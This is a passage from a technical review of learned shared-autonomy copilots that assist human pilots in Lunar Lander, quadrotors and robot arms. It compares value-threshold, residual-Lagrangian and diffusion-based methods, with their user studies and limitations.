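But these simulations cannot test the argument about feedback, because the simulated pilots follow fixed policies and cannot lose their feel for the controls, no matter how often the copilot overrides them. Some tolerance still helped two of them, so it has benefits unrelated to human psychology. Measuring how much more it helps a person would require people to fly with several values of $\alpha$.

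### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

The main user study had 12 participants, 11 men and one woman, with an average age of 24. Each practised for 20 attempts, then played 30 attempts alone and 30 with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either one. They also strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. The copilot had first trained without a pilot, and it kept training on each participant's data.

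All 12 participants landed at the site significantly more often with the copilot and crashed significantly less often. An analysis of variance gave $F(1,11)=165$ for success and $F(1,11)=260$ for crashes, with $p<0.0001$ for both. Participants took winding paths with sudden drops when flying alone but descended smoothly with the copilot, partly because the team switched between actions faster than a person can press keys. The teams also landed at the site more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often, so letting the pilot steer towards the site made the flight somewhat less safe.

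The participants' opinions were more mixed than their scores. They found the copilot particularly useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent. On a seven-point questionnaire, seven of the 12 agreed as strongly as possible that they preferred playing with it, but the group's average answer on whether they could anticipate its behaviour was 4.2, close to neutral. Nine agreed just as strongly that they played differently when the copilot was present. This matters for training, because a person's unassisted flights may then be a poor guide to the commands the copilot will receive.

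The complete system helped these players, but the study did not isolate the effect of the threshold rule. Reddy and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.6$ by judgement, to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. They applied it only while the participant was pressing a key, including an extra key that meant "do nothing". Otherwise $\alpha$ was 0 and the copilot flew by itself. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from moments when people let go and the copilot took over. The study compared the team only with the person alone and the copilot alone. A comparison with a copilot that always took its best action, or that took over only when no key was pressed, would have separated these effects.

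### Four people flying a quadrotor

Reddy and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real drone, a Parrot AR-Drone 2, in an indoor flight room. The pilot had 30 seconds to land on a small pad with the camera facing one of four objects: a red chair, a grey chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. Participants saw only the view from the drone's camera, so they could easily find the right object but had trouble finding the pad. The copilot knew the pad's location from a motion-capture system but did not know which object the pilot wanted to face. It chose from 18 actions, each combining a movement, such as forward or down, with an optional rotation.

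The copilot first trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a point with perfect sensors and no outside forces acting on it, then trained further on data from each participant. After two practice attempts, the four participants (three men and one woman) each flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot. They rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with the copilot. The improvements in success and crash rates were statistically significant ($p<0.01$), though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was so small. As in Lunar Lander, the human and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often.

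The settings in this study bypassed the threshold rule. While the participant pressed a key, $\alpha$ was 1, so the copilot accepted every command. When no key was down, $\alpha$ was 0 and the copilot took its own best action. The copilot never used the threshold to replace a command with a similar, safer one. The participant decided when to take control and when to give it up. Participants typically rotated the drone to face the object and then left the copilot to fly to the pad.

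The experiment is therefore evidence that a pilot and copilot can divide the task sensibly, and that a copilot can transfer from a crude simulator to a real aircraft. It does not test blending, and it requires little inference of intent. Once the pilot has pointed the camera and let go, the copilot mainly has to keep the heading steady while it flies to the pad. An ordinary autopilot with an on-off switch could divide the task in the same way. Consistent with this, all four participants agreed as strongly as possible that the copilot helped them land on the pad, but on average they disagreed that it helped them point the camera.

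### Choosing the similarity function and the tolerance

The rule needs a definition of similarity, which a designer has to write for each machine. In Lunar Lander, counting matching parts makes "right" and "off" equally similar to a "left" command, although steering right does the opposite of what the pilot asked. When the rule excludes every action that steers left, the count doesn't favor coasting over steering right. A better function could rank the settings from left to right, but the designer has to know that the order matters. Tan and colleagues object that having to design this function ties the method to a particular environment. One of their test beds is the video game Super Mario Bros., where 12 actions combine directions with running and jumping. If the player commands "run right" and the copilot rejects it, it isn't obvious whether "jump right" or plain "right" is closer to what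 the player meant.

The tolerance is just as hard to set. Tan and colleagues call $\alpha$ a "black-box hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone must tune without seeing what it will do. $\alpha$ does not specify how often the copilot will intervene or how much reward the pilot may lose, because both depend on the gap between the best and worst values in each situation. Tan and colleagues replace it with a limit on the interventions themselves. An earlier follow-up that they describe, Stochastic Q Bumpers (Bragg and Brunskill, 2020), stays closer to the original method but also aims to help people improve at the task. Farhadi and colleagues (2026) describe another extension, which blends the person's action with the copilot's instead of selecting one action from a list. A function sets how much each contributes.

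### New tasks and continuous controls

Schaff and Walter point out that this kind of copilot needs separate training for each task. The landing site can move between attempts because the training attempts covered many sites. But the Q-values include the reward for landing, so if the pilot wants to hover beside a floating target, the copilot will undervalue the commands that keep the craft in the air. Changing $\alpha$ would only change how often the copilot defers to the pilot; it wouldn't correct the values.

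The restriction to discrete actions is the most serious obstacle for robot arms. The rule must find the best and worst values and then compare every acceptable action with the command, which is easy for 6 or 18 actions. But an arm with seven joints and eleven speed settings per joint has $11^7$ combinations, about 19.5 million, and a joystick that moves smoothly has infinitely many positions. Tan and colleagues add that the method works only with learning algorithms that estimate action values. Many algorithms for continuous control adjust a policy directly and do not produce a value for each action.

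One way around this is to keep the list of actions short but make each action more powerful. In ARAS, described by Farhadi and colleagues in 2025, a deep Q-network selects high-level actions for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom. The user gives only a few simple commands, which the system turns into smooth movements. Farhadi and colleagues report that ARAS raised the success rate from 86% under manual control to 92.8%, with fewer keystrokes and shorter completion times. But ARAS relies on explicit goals, since it maintains a Bayesian belief about what the user wants and passes the most likely goal to the network. The copilot in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* instead adds a correction to the pilot's command, so it doesn't have to search a list of actions.

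## The residual method for continuous commands

When commands are continuous, a copilot can adjust the pilot's command instead of replacing it. For example, if the pilot sets the main engine to 40% power and the craft is falling too fast, the copilot can add 25 percentage points. This correction is called the *residual*. Schaff and Walter built their copilot around it, using a technique that others had developed for robots with no human pilot.

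### Correcting an existing controller

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, start with a controller $\pi_0$ that does a task imperfectly. They train a network $f$ whose output they add to the controller's:

$$\pi(s)=\pi_0(s)+f(s)$$

The old controller becomes part of the network's environment. An output of zero leaves the controller's action unchanged, and any other output shifts that action. Training adjusts only $f$, so the controller can be any program, even one that the learning algorithm cannot inspect or modify.

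In one test, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target. Its hand-written controller suited a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and when Silver and colleagues lowered the friction to 0.18, the arm pushed the block off the table. After a million simulator steps, the residual had learned to correct this. A network trained from scratch for equally long never touched the block. The arm earned a reward only when the block reached the target, which random movements almost never achieve. Small variations on a nearly adequate controller succeed more often, so the residual has rewards to learn from.

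Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, developed the same idea independently and trained a real arm to insert a block between two standing blocks. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-written controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, with or without the residual. When they were misaligned, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the residual, after less than three hours of training. The residual could also compensate for a constant error deliberately added to the controls.

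The technique is still in use. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes several systems that add residuals to large networks trained by imitation, and its own method uses human interventions to learn what the residual should correct.

### Putting a person in the controller's place

Schaff and Walter replace the controller with the pilot. The copilot observes the state $s$ and the pilot's command $a_h$ and outputs a correction $a_r$, and the machine executes the sum:

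$$a=a_h+a_r$$

The residual method removes the need for a list of actions and a hand-made similarity function. The length of the correction, $\lVert a_r\rVert$, measures how far the machine departs from the command. If steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), changing full left to no steering takes a correction of 1, and changing it to full right takes a correction of 2. The designer still has to choose the scales. For example, a drone command consists of one thrust and three torques, and their units determine how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another.

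A person also differs from a hand-written controller in wanting their commands followed. Silver and colleagues let the residual grow as large as the reward justifies, and if the controller is poor, they treat its output as little more than a hint about where to explore. A copilot that treated a pilot's commands this way would take control of the craft. Schaff and Walter therefore look for the smallest average correction that keeps the goal-agnostic return $J$ above the threshold $d$.

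### How the multiplier enforces the threshold

They turn the constraint into a penalty with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi_r}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big]+\lambda\,\big(d-J(\pi_r)\big)\Big\}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty rate for violating the constraint. Each point by which the return falls short of $d$ adds $\lambda$ to the copilot's penalty, in the same units as the size of its corrections.

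Suppose that $d=100$ and that the copilot has only two policies to choose from. The light policy makes corrections of average size 0.1 and earns a return of 40. The firm policy makes corrections of average size 0.3 and earns 120. Their scores, where lower is better, are

$$\text{light: }\;0.1+\lambda(100-40)=0.1+60\lambda,\qquad \text{firm: }\;0.3+\lambda(100-120)=0.3-20\lambda$$

At $\lambda=0$ the light policy scores higher, although its return is far below the threshold. The firm policy scores higher when $0.3-20\lambda<0.1+60\lambda$, or $\lambda>0.2/80=0.0025$.

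Nobody has to work out that number in advance, because the training program adjusts $\lambda$ after each round of flights:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(d-J)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.00001, every round flown with the light policy raises $\lambda$ by 0.0006. $\lambda$ starts at zero and reaches 0.0030 after five rounds, at which point the firm policy takes over. If the firm policy had also fallen short of 100, $\lambda$ would have kept rising, because $d-J$ is positive while the copilot violates the constraint.

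The firm policy's return exceeds the threshold, so $\lambda$ now falls by 0.0002 per round. After three rounds it reaches 0.0024, and the light policy scores better again. One round of the light policy raises $\lambda$ back to 0.0030. If the copilot always switched at once to the better-scoring policy, it would repeat this cycle forever, with one light round for every three firm ones. The average return over the cycle is $(40+3\times120)/4=100$, which equals the threshold.

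A real network can represent many policies between these two and may settle on one of them, but oscillation is a known problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the usual update to integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. The multiplier can therefore stay high after a violation has ended, or rise too late to prevent one. They add terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing, which reduces the oscillation. Schaff and Walter use the usual update, without these terms.

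### Training the copilot

Schaff and Walter train the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). This algorithm makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. For each part of the correction, the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, from which the copilot draws its action. In each round of training, a simulated pilot and the copilot fly together for a fixed number of steps. The program then changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

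$$L_\theta=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big]+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{PPO}}$$

and changes $\lambda$ to increase

$$L_\lambda=\log(1+e^{\lambda})\,\big(d-J\big)$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual loss, which falls as the policy earns more goal-agnostic reward. The logarithm in the second formula keeps the multiplier's weight positive. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ in the first formula stops the loss from growing without limit, without changing which policy scores best at a given $\lambda$. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) use a similar rescaling in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They train robots to use as little control effort as possible while keeping the task reward above a floor, which is the same form of problem. They explain that $\lambda$ may grow very large early in training, when the robot cannot yet do the task, and that large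 swings in the loss can make learning unstable.

PPO learns on-policy, so it needs new flights after every update. Schaff and Walter trained for 100 million steps, which would take a person more than 23 days of continuous play at Lunar Lander's 50 frames per second. They therefore trained with programs that imitate novice players rather than with people. Tan and colleagues object that the method works only with on-policy algorithms. This limitation comes more from the implementation than from the constrained problem, because Bohez and colleagues solve a problem of the same form with an off-policy algorithm, which reuses old data.

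For the first 100,000 steps, the copilot outputs zero. The pilot flies alone while the network learns only to predict the pilot's return. Silver and colleagues explain that this kind of warm-up is used because the policy learns from those predictions, and its first updates can make a good controller worse if the predictions are still poor. They also set the network's final layer to zero so that it initially leaves the controller's actions unchanged. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a million-step warm-up for a robot hand and reports that starting with small corrections centred on zero greatly improved training.

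### Tests against a placebo

Schaff and Walter tested the copilot with people by comparing it with a placebo that left every command unchanged. Participants knew the two only as "copilot A" and "copilot B". They first practised alone for 10 or 20 attempts. They then practised with each copilot before flying 20 test attempts with it. Schaff and Walter randomized the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one.

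In the first study, 16 men with an average age of 26 played both Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher, in which the pilot flies to a target floating at a random position. Schaff and Walter used the same learned copilot for both games and did not adapt it to any participant. With the copilot, participants landed successfully in about 90% of Lunar Lander attempts. All 16 performed significantly better with the copilot than with the placebo in both games, and the largest individual $p$-value was 0.00001 in Lunar Lander and 0.004 in Lunar Reacher.

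Participants in Reddy and colleagues' study landed in 30% to 80% of attempts, even though their copilot had task feedback. Schaff and Walter acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the controls and the strength of the craft's legs differed between the two studies.

Participants rated each copilot on a five-point scale for helpfulness, responsiveness, trustworthiness, collaboration and consistency. In both games, the learned copilot scored significantly higher than the placebo on all five. The consistency result is odd, because the placebo consistently did nothing. Schaff and Walter suggest that participants who did not yet understand the craft's physics may have blamed the placebo for the craft's unpredictable movements. If so, the ratings partly reflect how well the flight went, and high scores for trust or responsiveness are weaker evidence that people felt in control.

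The second study used a simulated drone that could move and rotate in all directions, with random gusts of wind. The participants were 14 men and two women with an average age of 27. With the learned copilot, seven of the 16 reached the target significantly more often and 11 crashed significantly less often ($p<0.05$). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 such tests, so the copilot clearly helped the group. But with only 20 attempts per condition, the tests could easily miss a moderate improvement in one person, so it is unclear whether the other nine benefited.

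The drone copilot scored higher than the placebo for helpfulness, trustworthiness and collaboration. Schaff and Walter report no such advantage for responsiveness or consistency. This fits participants' common complaint that the copilot overrode them to stabilize the drone.

A placebo controls for the encouragement people may get from believing that they have help. The control was probably imperfect here, since anyone who had just practised alone could notice that one copilot changed nothing. One of Schaff and Walter's reviewers at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems wanted stronger comparisons, such as a copilot that intervened equally often but at random moments. Without that comparison, the studies show that this copilot is better than no help, but not how much of the benefit depends on its timing. Another reviewer asked for a direct comparison with Reddy and colleagues' method,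 including a test of that copilot on the floating-target task.

### What the copilot can do without the goal

The copilot's reward does not depend on a destination, so the copilot can help pilots reach destinations that its designers did not consider. Lunar Reacher required manoeuvres that the copilot had not encountered in training, such as flying to a top corner of the screen. Pilots can also change their minds halfway through an attempt, which would violate the fixed-goal assumption in Javdani and colleagues' formulation.

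In exchange, the copilot cannot help with the part of a task that depends on the goal. A craft that lands gently beside the flags earns the same goal-agnostic reward as one that lands between them, so training does not teach the copilot to correct the pilot's aim. If a pilot who wants the right-hand site keeps steering left by mistake, a Bayesian copilot would become certain of the wrong site. The residual copilot does not, but it lets the pilot land in the wrong place as long as the craft is flying safely. Johannink and colleagues' residual could cancel a constant error because its reward measured the distance to the goal.

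How much this matters depends on why the pilot is failing. The human participants could see the flags and mostly needed help staying upright. In simulation, the copilot cut the Lunar Lander crash rate of the weak imitation pilots it had trained with from 99.6% to 1.5%, but their success rate stayed at 0.3%. A copilot for robot-arm assembly in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* learns some task-specific skill from its success reward.

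"No knowledge of the goal" is also an overstatement. Schaff and Walter's project page describes a copilot with "no explicit or implicit knowledge" of the goal, but the abstract of the final paper makes an exception for the constraints. The exception matters because the copilot's reward favours keeping the craft slow and upright, which helps with both landing and reaching a floating target. Neither game tests a pilot who wants to fly fast or perform a roll. One reviewer made the related objection that the copilot generalizes across tasks because the person supplies everything specific to the task.

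For the drone experiment, Schaff and Walter list the target's position among the 15 numbers that describe the drone's state, but do not say whether they removed it from the copilot's input. It would probably have had little effect, since no term in the copilot's reward refers to the target, but Lunar Reacher is the clearer demonstration.

A second reviewer pointed out that the copilot, although model-free, trains in a simulator that contains the physics. Its corrections may not work on a real machine that behaves differently from the simulator.

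### Choosing the threshold

The threshold $d$ is in units of reward, which are hard to relate to anything a user cares about. $J$ is a discounted total, so the effect of a crash on it depends on when the crash happens. If the only reward were a penalty of 100 points for crashing, $d=-5$ would allow crashes in up to 5% of attempts without discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash 300 steps into an attempt lowers $J$ by only $100\times0.99^{300}\approx4.9$ points, so a copilot that let every attempt end in a crash at that point would satisfy the constraint. Penalties for fuel, speed and tilt make $d$ even harder to interpret, because rare crashes with wasteful flying can give the same total as more frequent crashes with economical flying.

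The threshold $d$ can be too high or too low. If no policy can reach $d$, the multiplier keeps growing until the size of the corrections hardly matters, and the copilot takes as much control as it can use. A threshold of 130 would cause this problem in the example with two policies. If the pilots already exceed $d$ without help, the smallest sufficient correction is zero, so the copilot learns to do nothing. Which thresholds work therefore depends partly on how good the training pilots are.

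A reviewer asked how Schaff and Walter weighted the parts of the reward and whether the results were sensitive to the weights. The published paper gives neither the weights nor the value of $d$, although Schaff and Walter released their code and trained copilots. Anyone applying the method to a new machine therefore has to find a threshold by experiment, and each trial requires another training run.

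Bohez and colleagues offer a way to avoid some of this. They feed the desired threshold to the network as an extra input and vary it during training, so a single policy learns to act for a range of thresholds. Their robots had no human pilot, but a copilot trained this way could let each user adjust the level of assistance without retraining. Its reward would still need sensible weights.

### Why an average is no guarantee

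Even a well-chosen threshold constrains only the average over many flights. In the earlier example, a copilot could use the light policy in one attempt out of four and the firm policy in the rest. Its average return would be exactly 100, and its average correction would be $(0.1+3\times0.3)/4=0.25$, which is smaller than the firm policy's 0.3. This mixture therefore scores better under the objective than using the firm policy every time, even though a quarter of the attempts return only 40. Because the objective penalizes corrections, optimizing it tends to push the average return down to the threshold.

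The average is also taken over the pilots used in training, so the constraint may be satisfied even if one pilot crashes often. For example, if nine of ten pilots never crash and the tenth crashes half the time, the overall crash rate is 5%.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this gap for simulated robots that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. Each episode had a safety budget of 25 cost points. They trained robots with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and averaged the cost of the worst 10% of episodes. For the policies they report, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies exceeded the budget even on average across all episodes, so adding a Lagrange multiplier to the training objective does not guarantee that the finished policy satisfies the constraint. One algorithm kept its average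 cost within the budget, at 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and it barely performed the task.

Stricter constraints worked on some tasks but not others. In the navigation task with dense hazards, performance collapsed before the worst episodes came within the budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing much performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A copilot that makes only small corrections has less freedom to produce such episodes than the robots in these tasks, which had no pilots and chose all their own actions.

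The constraint is even looser within a single flight, because a long stretch of good flying can offset a dangerous moment in the total. Bohez and colleagues address this by learning a separate multiplier for each state, so that the expected return has to meet the floor in every state the robot visits, though they note that this may be impossible in some states. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking each action, just before the machine executes it, against a limit calculated from the remaining budget and time.

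### Capping the correction

Schaff and Walter's penalty on corrections is an average as well. An average size of 0.1 is compatible with leaving the pilot alone in 95% of steps and turning full left into full right, a correction of 2, in the other 5%. A designer who wants to rule this out can cap each part of the correction:

$$a=a_h+c\,a_r,\qquad -1\le a_r\le 1$$

With $c=0.2$, a steering command of 0.5 produces a final command between 0.3 and 0.7. The copilot can weaken or strengthen the pilot's command but cannot reverse one stronger than 0.2. This limit holds at every step and for every pilot, even if training went badly. A designer can express it in engine power or degrees of steering instead of points of reward.

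Several recent systems restrict the learned part in a similar way. The assembly copilot multiplies its correction by a fixed scale, and the robot also limits how far its joints can move in one step. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) describes a supervisor for fixed-wing aircraft that keeps a conventional autopilot in control and adds only bounded corrections to its commanded speed, altitude and heading. In simulation, the average tracking error was 45 metres, compared with 339 metres for the autopilot alone. Part of that improvement may come from an energy-management routine that the autopilot lacked. A simpler residual supervisor with the same routine had an error of 89 metres. The corrections also made the aircraft hold its airspeed less accurately and use more control effort.

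A cap limits what the copilot can do in one step, but small corrections add up. If the pilot centres the stick and the copilot steers left at 0.2 for several seconds, the craft will drift a long way. A pilot who notices can stop this by steering right. The cap can also prevent the copilot from saving the craft. If the pilot holds full left while the craft is tipping over, recovery may require a correction of 1 or more, but the copilot can supply only 0.2.

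## Learning from demonstrations when no reward is available

Training the value-threshold and residual copilots requires a reward and usually a *surrogate pilot*, a program that imitates a person. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) object to both in *To the Noise and Back*, because a reward that produces the right behaviour is hard to write, and a surrogate that flies unlike real people can produce a copilot that real people can't work with.

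When no reward is available, Yoneda and colleagues train the copilot on recordings of the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took. The expert pursued a different goal in each attempt, and the researchers delete the goal from the data before training. In the remaining Lunar Lander data, experts steer sometimes left and sometimes right from similar positions, but rarely let the craft tip over. The copilot learns this range of good actions and moves the pilot's commands towards it. Because no pilot takes part in training, one copilot can serve many pilots.

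Most of the simulated tasks still used a reward to produce the demonstrations. The expert in these tasks was a program trained by reinforcement learning with the goal visible, and Yoneda and colleagues kept only its successful attempts. The method saves the most work when people can demonstrate a task but would struggle to write a reward function for it.

### How a diffusion model generates an action

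A *diffusion model* is a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. Such models are best known for producing images, but here the examples are actions. Training starts by spoiling demonstrated actions with random noise. After $k$ of $K$ noising steps, a demonstrated action $x_0$ has become

$$x_k=w_k\,x_0+\sqrt{1-w_k^2}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight $w_k$ starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows, so the last step leaves almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy action, the step number $k$ and the state $s$ (without noise), and guesses $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error of the guess:

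$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,s)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

To generate an action, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise the network estimates, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this $K$ times. The result is an action that an expert might take in that state. If experts steer left in half the recordings and right in the other half, some runs generate a left turn and others a right turn. A network trained to predict the expert's action with the least squared error would instead output the average, which is straight ahead.

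### Partial diffusion

Starting from pure noise ignores the pilot. Yoneda and colleagues therefore start from the pilot's command and noise it only part of the way. The *forward diffusion ratio* $\rho$ sets how far. At each moment of the flight, the copilot does the following:

1. It computes the number of noising steps, $k=\rho K$. With $K=50$ and $\rho=0.4$, this is 20.
2. It noises the pilot's command $a^h$ to that level in one calculation, $w_k a^h+\sqrt{1-w_k^2}\,\epsilon$.
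3. It runs the denoising process for the same number of steps, giving the network the current state each time.
4. It executes the result.

At $\rho=0$ the command passes through unchanged, and at $\rho=1$ the noise erases it. A designer can change $\rho$ without retraining, but changing the residual copilot's threshold $d$ requires it. Image-editing programs use the same procedure to turn a rough sketch into a realistic picture.

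To see what $\rho$ does, suppose that in the current state the demonstrations contain only two steering actions, −1 (full left) and +1 (full right), equally often, and the pilot commands +1. A perfect denoiser that added no randomness of its own would map noised commands above 0 to +1 and those below 0 to −1. If the noised command is $0.8a^h$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the denoiser would reverse the pilot's command about 9% of the time. With $0.4a^h$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.92, it would do so about 33% of the time, and with complete noising, half the time.

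The average output is $0.91-0.09=0.82$ at the first noise level, 0.34 at the second and 0 after complete noising. A few reversals do little harm in Lunar Lander because the next command arrives a fiftieth of a second later, but the pilot's average influence shrinks as $\rho$ grows. Reversals are more serious when a step is hard to undo, such as opening a gripper. The actual denoising process adds fresh noise, which makes reversals more frequent. Even a perfect version of it would reverse 13% of commands at the first level and 42% at the second. Weak commands are also easier to reverse, and a command of +0.3 crosses the midpoint about 34% of the time even at the lower noise level.

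A very small $\rho$ avoids these reversals, but the denoiser then changes so little that a command no expert would give stays almost as bad as it was. As $\rho$ increases, success should first rise because the copilot repairs more bad commands, and then fall because the noise removes the information about where the pilot wants to go.

### Surrogate pilots and a peak at 0.4

Yoneda and colleagues found this rise and fall in their experiments. They tested each surrogate pilot in 300 attempts at Lunar Lander with continuous controls. The lagging and noisy pilots have the same impairments as those used by Reddy and colleagues. Crashes in the table include attempts in which the lander left the screen.

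| Pilot | Success alone | Success, ρ = 0.4 | Success, ρ = 1 | Crashes alone | Crashes, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 21% | 75% | 26% | 77% | 10% |
| Noisy | 21% | 68% | 29% | 28% | 8% |
| Entirely random | 0% | 25% | 28% | 100% | 19% |
| Always commands zero | 0% | 27% | 28% | 100% | 19% |
| Expert | 78% | 79% | 29% | 12% | 8% |

The last two pilots don't know the goal, so their results show how well the copilot does just by landing somewhere sensible. At $\rho=1$ every pilot, including the expert, falls to roughly that level. At $\rho=0.4$ the lagging and noisy pilots do much better, so their commands must still convey the goal. Reddy and colleagues' lagging pilot reached only 29% with the value-threshold copilot, though the two games had different controls.

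The best ratio depends on the task. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones, Yoneda and colleagues used $\rho=0.2$. The copilot raised the lagging pilot's success rate from 42% to 74%, but the pilot now pushed the block into the wrong zone in about 4% of attempts. When working alone, it had failed only by running out of time. The expert's success rate fell from 99% to 95% with the copilot.

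### Tests with people

Seventeen people then flew Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher with the diffusion copilot and with a placebo, as in Schaff and Walter's studies. They made ten practice attempts and ten test attempts with each copilot. In Lunar Lander, success rose from 2% with the placebo to 32% with the diffusion copilot (from 3 to 55 landings in 170 attempts), and in Lunar Reacher it rose from 17% to 35%. Both improvements were statistically significant, and participants rated the diffusion copilot higher on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including responsiveness.

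The improvement in Lunar Lander is large, but participants still crashed or left the screen in 61% of attempts with the copilot. The random surrogate did so in 19% and landed almost as often as they did. One plausible reason is that random commands tend to cancel out, whereas a struggling person may hold a thruster at full power for a second, and part of that command remains each time noise is added. Such a person also reaches states that successful experts rarely visit, so the network has seen few examples of them. Yoneda and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation but suspect that it is not critical, because corrected actions tend to bring the machine back to familiar states, though the human crash rate gives some reason to doubt this.

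People had less trouble with a real robot arm. Fourteen participants used two joysticks and a video feed to place a disk with a hole in it on one of two posts. The copilot raised success from 89% to 100% and cut the average attempt from 209 steps to 144. Participants rated it higher than the placebo on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that people felt it ignored their input because it strongly corrected movements away from both posts.

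### FlashBack: one denoising step instead of many

At $\rho=0.4$, the copilot has to run its network 20 times for every command. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to one run with a *consistency model*. It first trains a diffusion model whose denoising process adds no fresh noise, so each noisy action follows a fixed path to a clean one. It then trains a second network on pairs of neighbouring points along these paths. Both points in a pair lead to the same clean action, so the network is trained to give the same output for both, and to leave clean actions unchanged. From these two requirements, it learns to map any point on a path directly to the clean action at the end.

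The copilot also stops adding noise to the pilot's command. It treats the command as an expert action that is already noisy. The designer chooses how much noise to assume, and this setting has the same role as $\rho$. In the example with two demonstrated actions, an ideal version would always turn a command of +0.3 into +1. But if a pilot who wants to go right commands −0.3 by mistake, it would steer full left.

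Sun and colleagues describe this as moving each command to the nearest expert action. Their proof covers an ideal denoiser that returns an average of the demonstrated actions, weighted toward those nearest the command. That average is close to the nearest action only when the assumed noise is small. With demonstrated actions at −1 and +1 and an assumed standard deviation of 1, a command of +0.3 would give about 0.29, which is not close to either action. The consistency model is trained to follow the whole denoising path instead, so the proof supports the description only loosely.

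They compared the one-step copilot with partial diffusion on Lunar Lander and two insertion tasks for a simulated robot arm. The peg had 1 centimetre of clearance and the charger plug had half a millimetre. Two surrogate pilots are new. The jittery pilot adds a small random error to every expert action, and the slow pilot gives the right commands at reduced strength.

| Task | Pilot | Success alone | Partial diffusion | One step | One step with dynamics model |
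|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Lagging | 40% | 76% | 88% | 91% |
| | Noisy | 26% | 56% | 85% | 89% |
| | Jittery | 17% | 74% | 94% | 95% |
| | Slow | 75% | 93% | 80% | 79% |
| Peg | Lagging | 39% | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| | Noisy | 24% | 28% | 72% | 69% |
| | Jittery | 20% | 40% | 69% | 58% |
| | Slow | 30% | 29% | 60% | 35% |
| Charger plug | Lagging | 22% | 0% | 29% | 22% |
| | Noisy | 17% | 0% | 37% | 57% |
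| | Jittery | 32% | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| | Slow | 29% | 0% | 36% | 50% |

In Lunar Lander, the one-step copilots took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per command. Partial diffusion, the older method, took 10 to 19 milliseconds, which is barely fast enough for the game. The difference matters more for larger networks and faster control loops.

Partial diffusion took only 3 to 5 milliseconds on the peg, so speed doesn't explain the gap in success on the insertion tasks. On the charger plug, every pilot did worse with it than without help. Sun and colleagues tried ten noise schedules without success and attribute the failure to the method's sensitivity to the noise schedule. The one-step copilot used the same settings for all the tasks.

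The slow pilot in Lunar Lander is the exception, reaching 93% success and 3% crashes with partial diffusion but 80% and 11% with the one-step copilot. This is possibly because a half-strength command is already close to some gentle expert action, so a copilot that makes the smallest plausible correction leaves it too weak. The random noise in partial diffusion may push the command towards the stronger actions that experts take more often. The weakness is not general, since the one-step copilot did help the slow pilot with both insertion tasks.

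The last column shows a variant with a learned dynamics model, a separate network that predicts the next state from the current state and the pilot's command. The copilot receives the direction of the predicted change as a clue to the pilot's intent. In the Lunar Lander and peg tests with noisy pilots, success stayed fairly level even when the assumed noise was well above its best value, which makes the setting easier to choose. But the variant did worse than the basic version with all four pilots on the peg task, and it adds little when the pilot's errors are very large. The dynamics model also means the variant is no longer model-free in the usual sense, although it still uses no goal list or human model.

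For the experiment with a real arm, two human operators recorded 180 demonstration insertions in one hour. Ten participants then inserted pegs using a VR controller and a side-mounted camera feed, and the variant with the dynamics model raised their success rate from 67% to 83%. The gain is encouraging but fairly small, at ten more insertions in 60 attempts per condition. Average completion time fell from 28 to 24 seconds. Sun and colleagues could not find settings that made partial diffusion work reliably on this task, so they compared the copilot only with unassisted control.

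### Pretrained robot policies as the source of good actions

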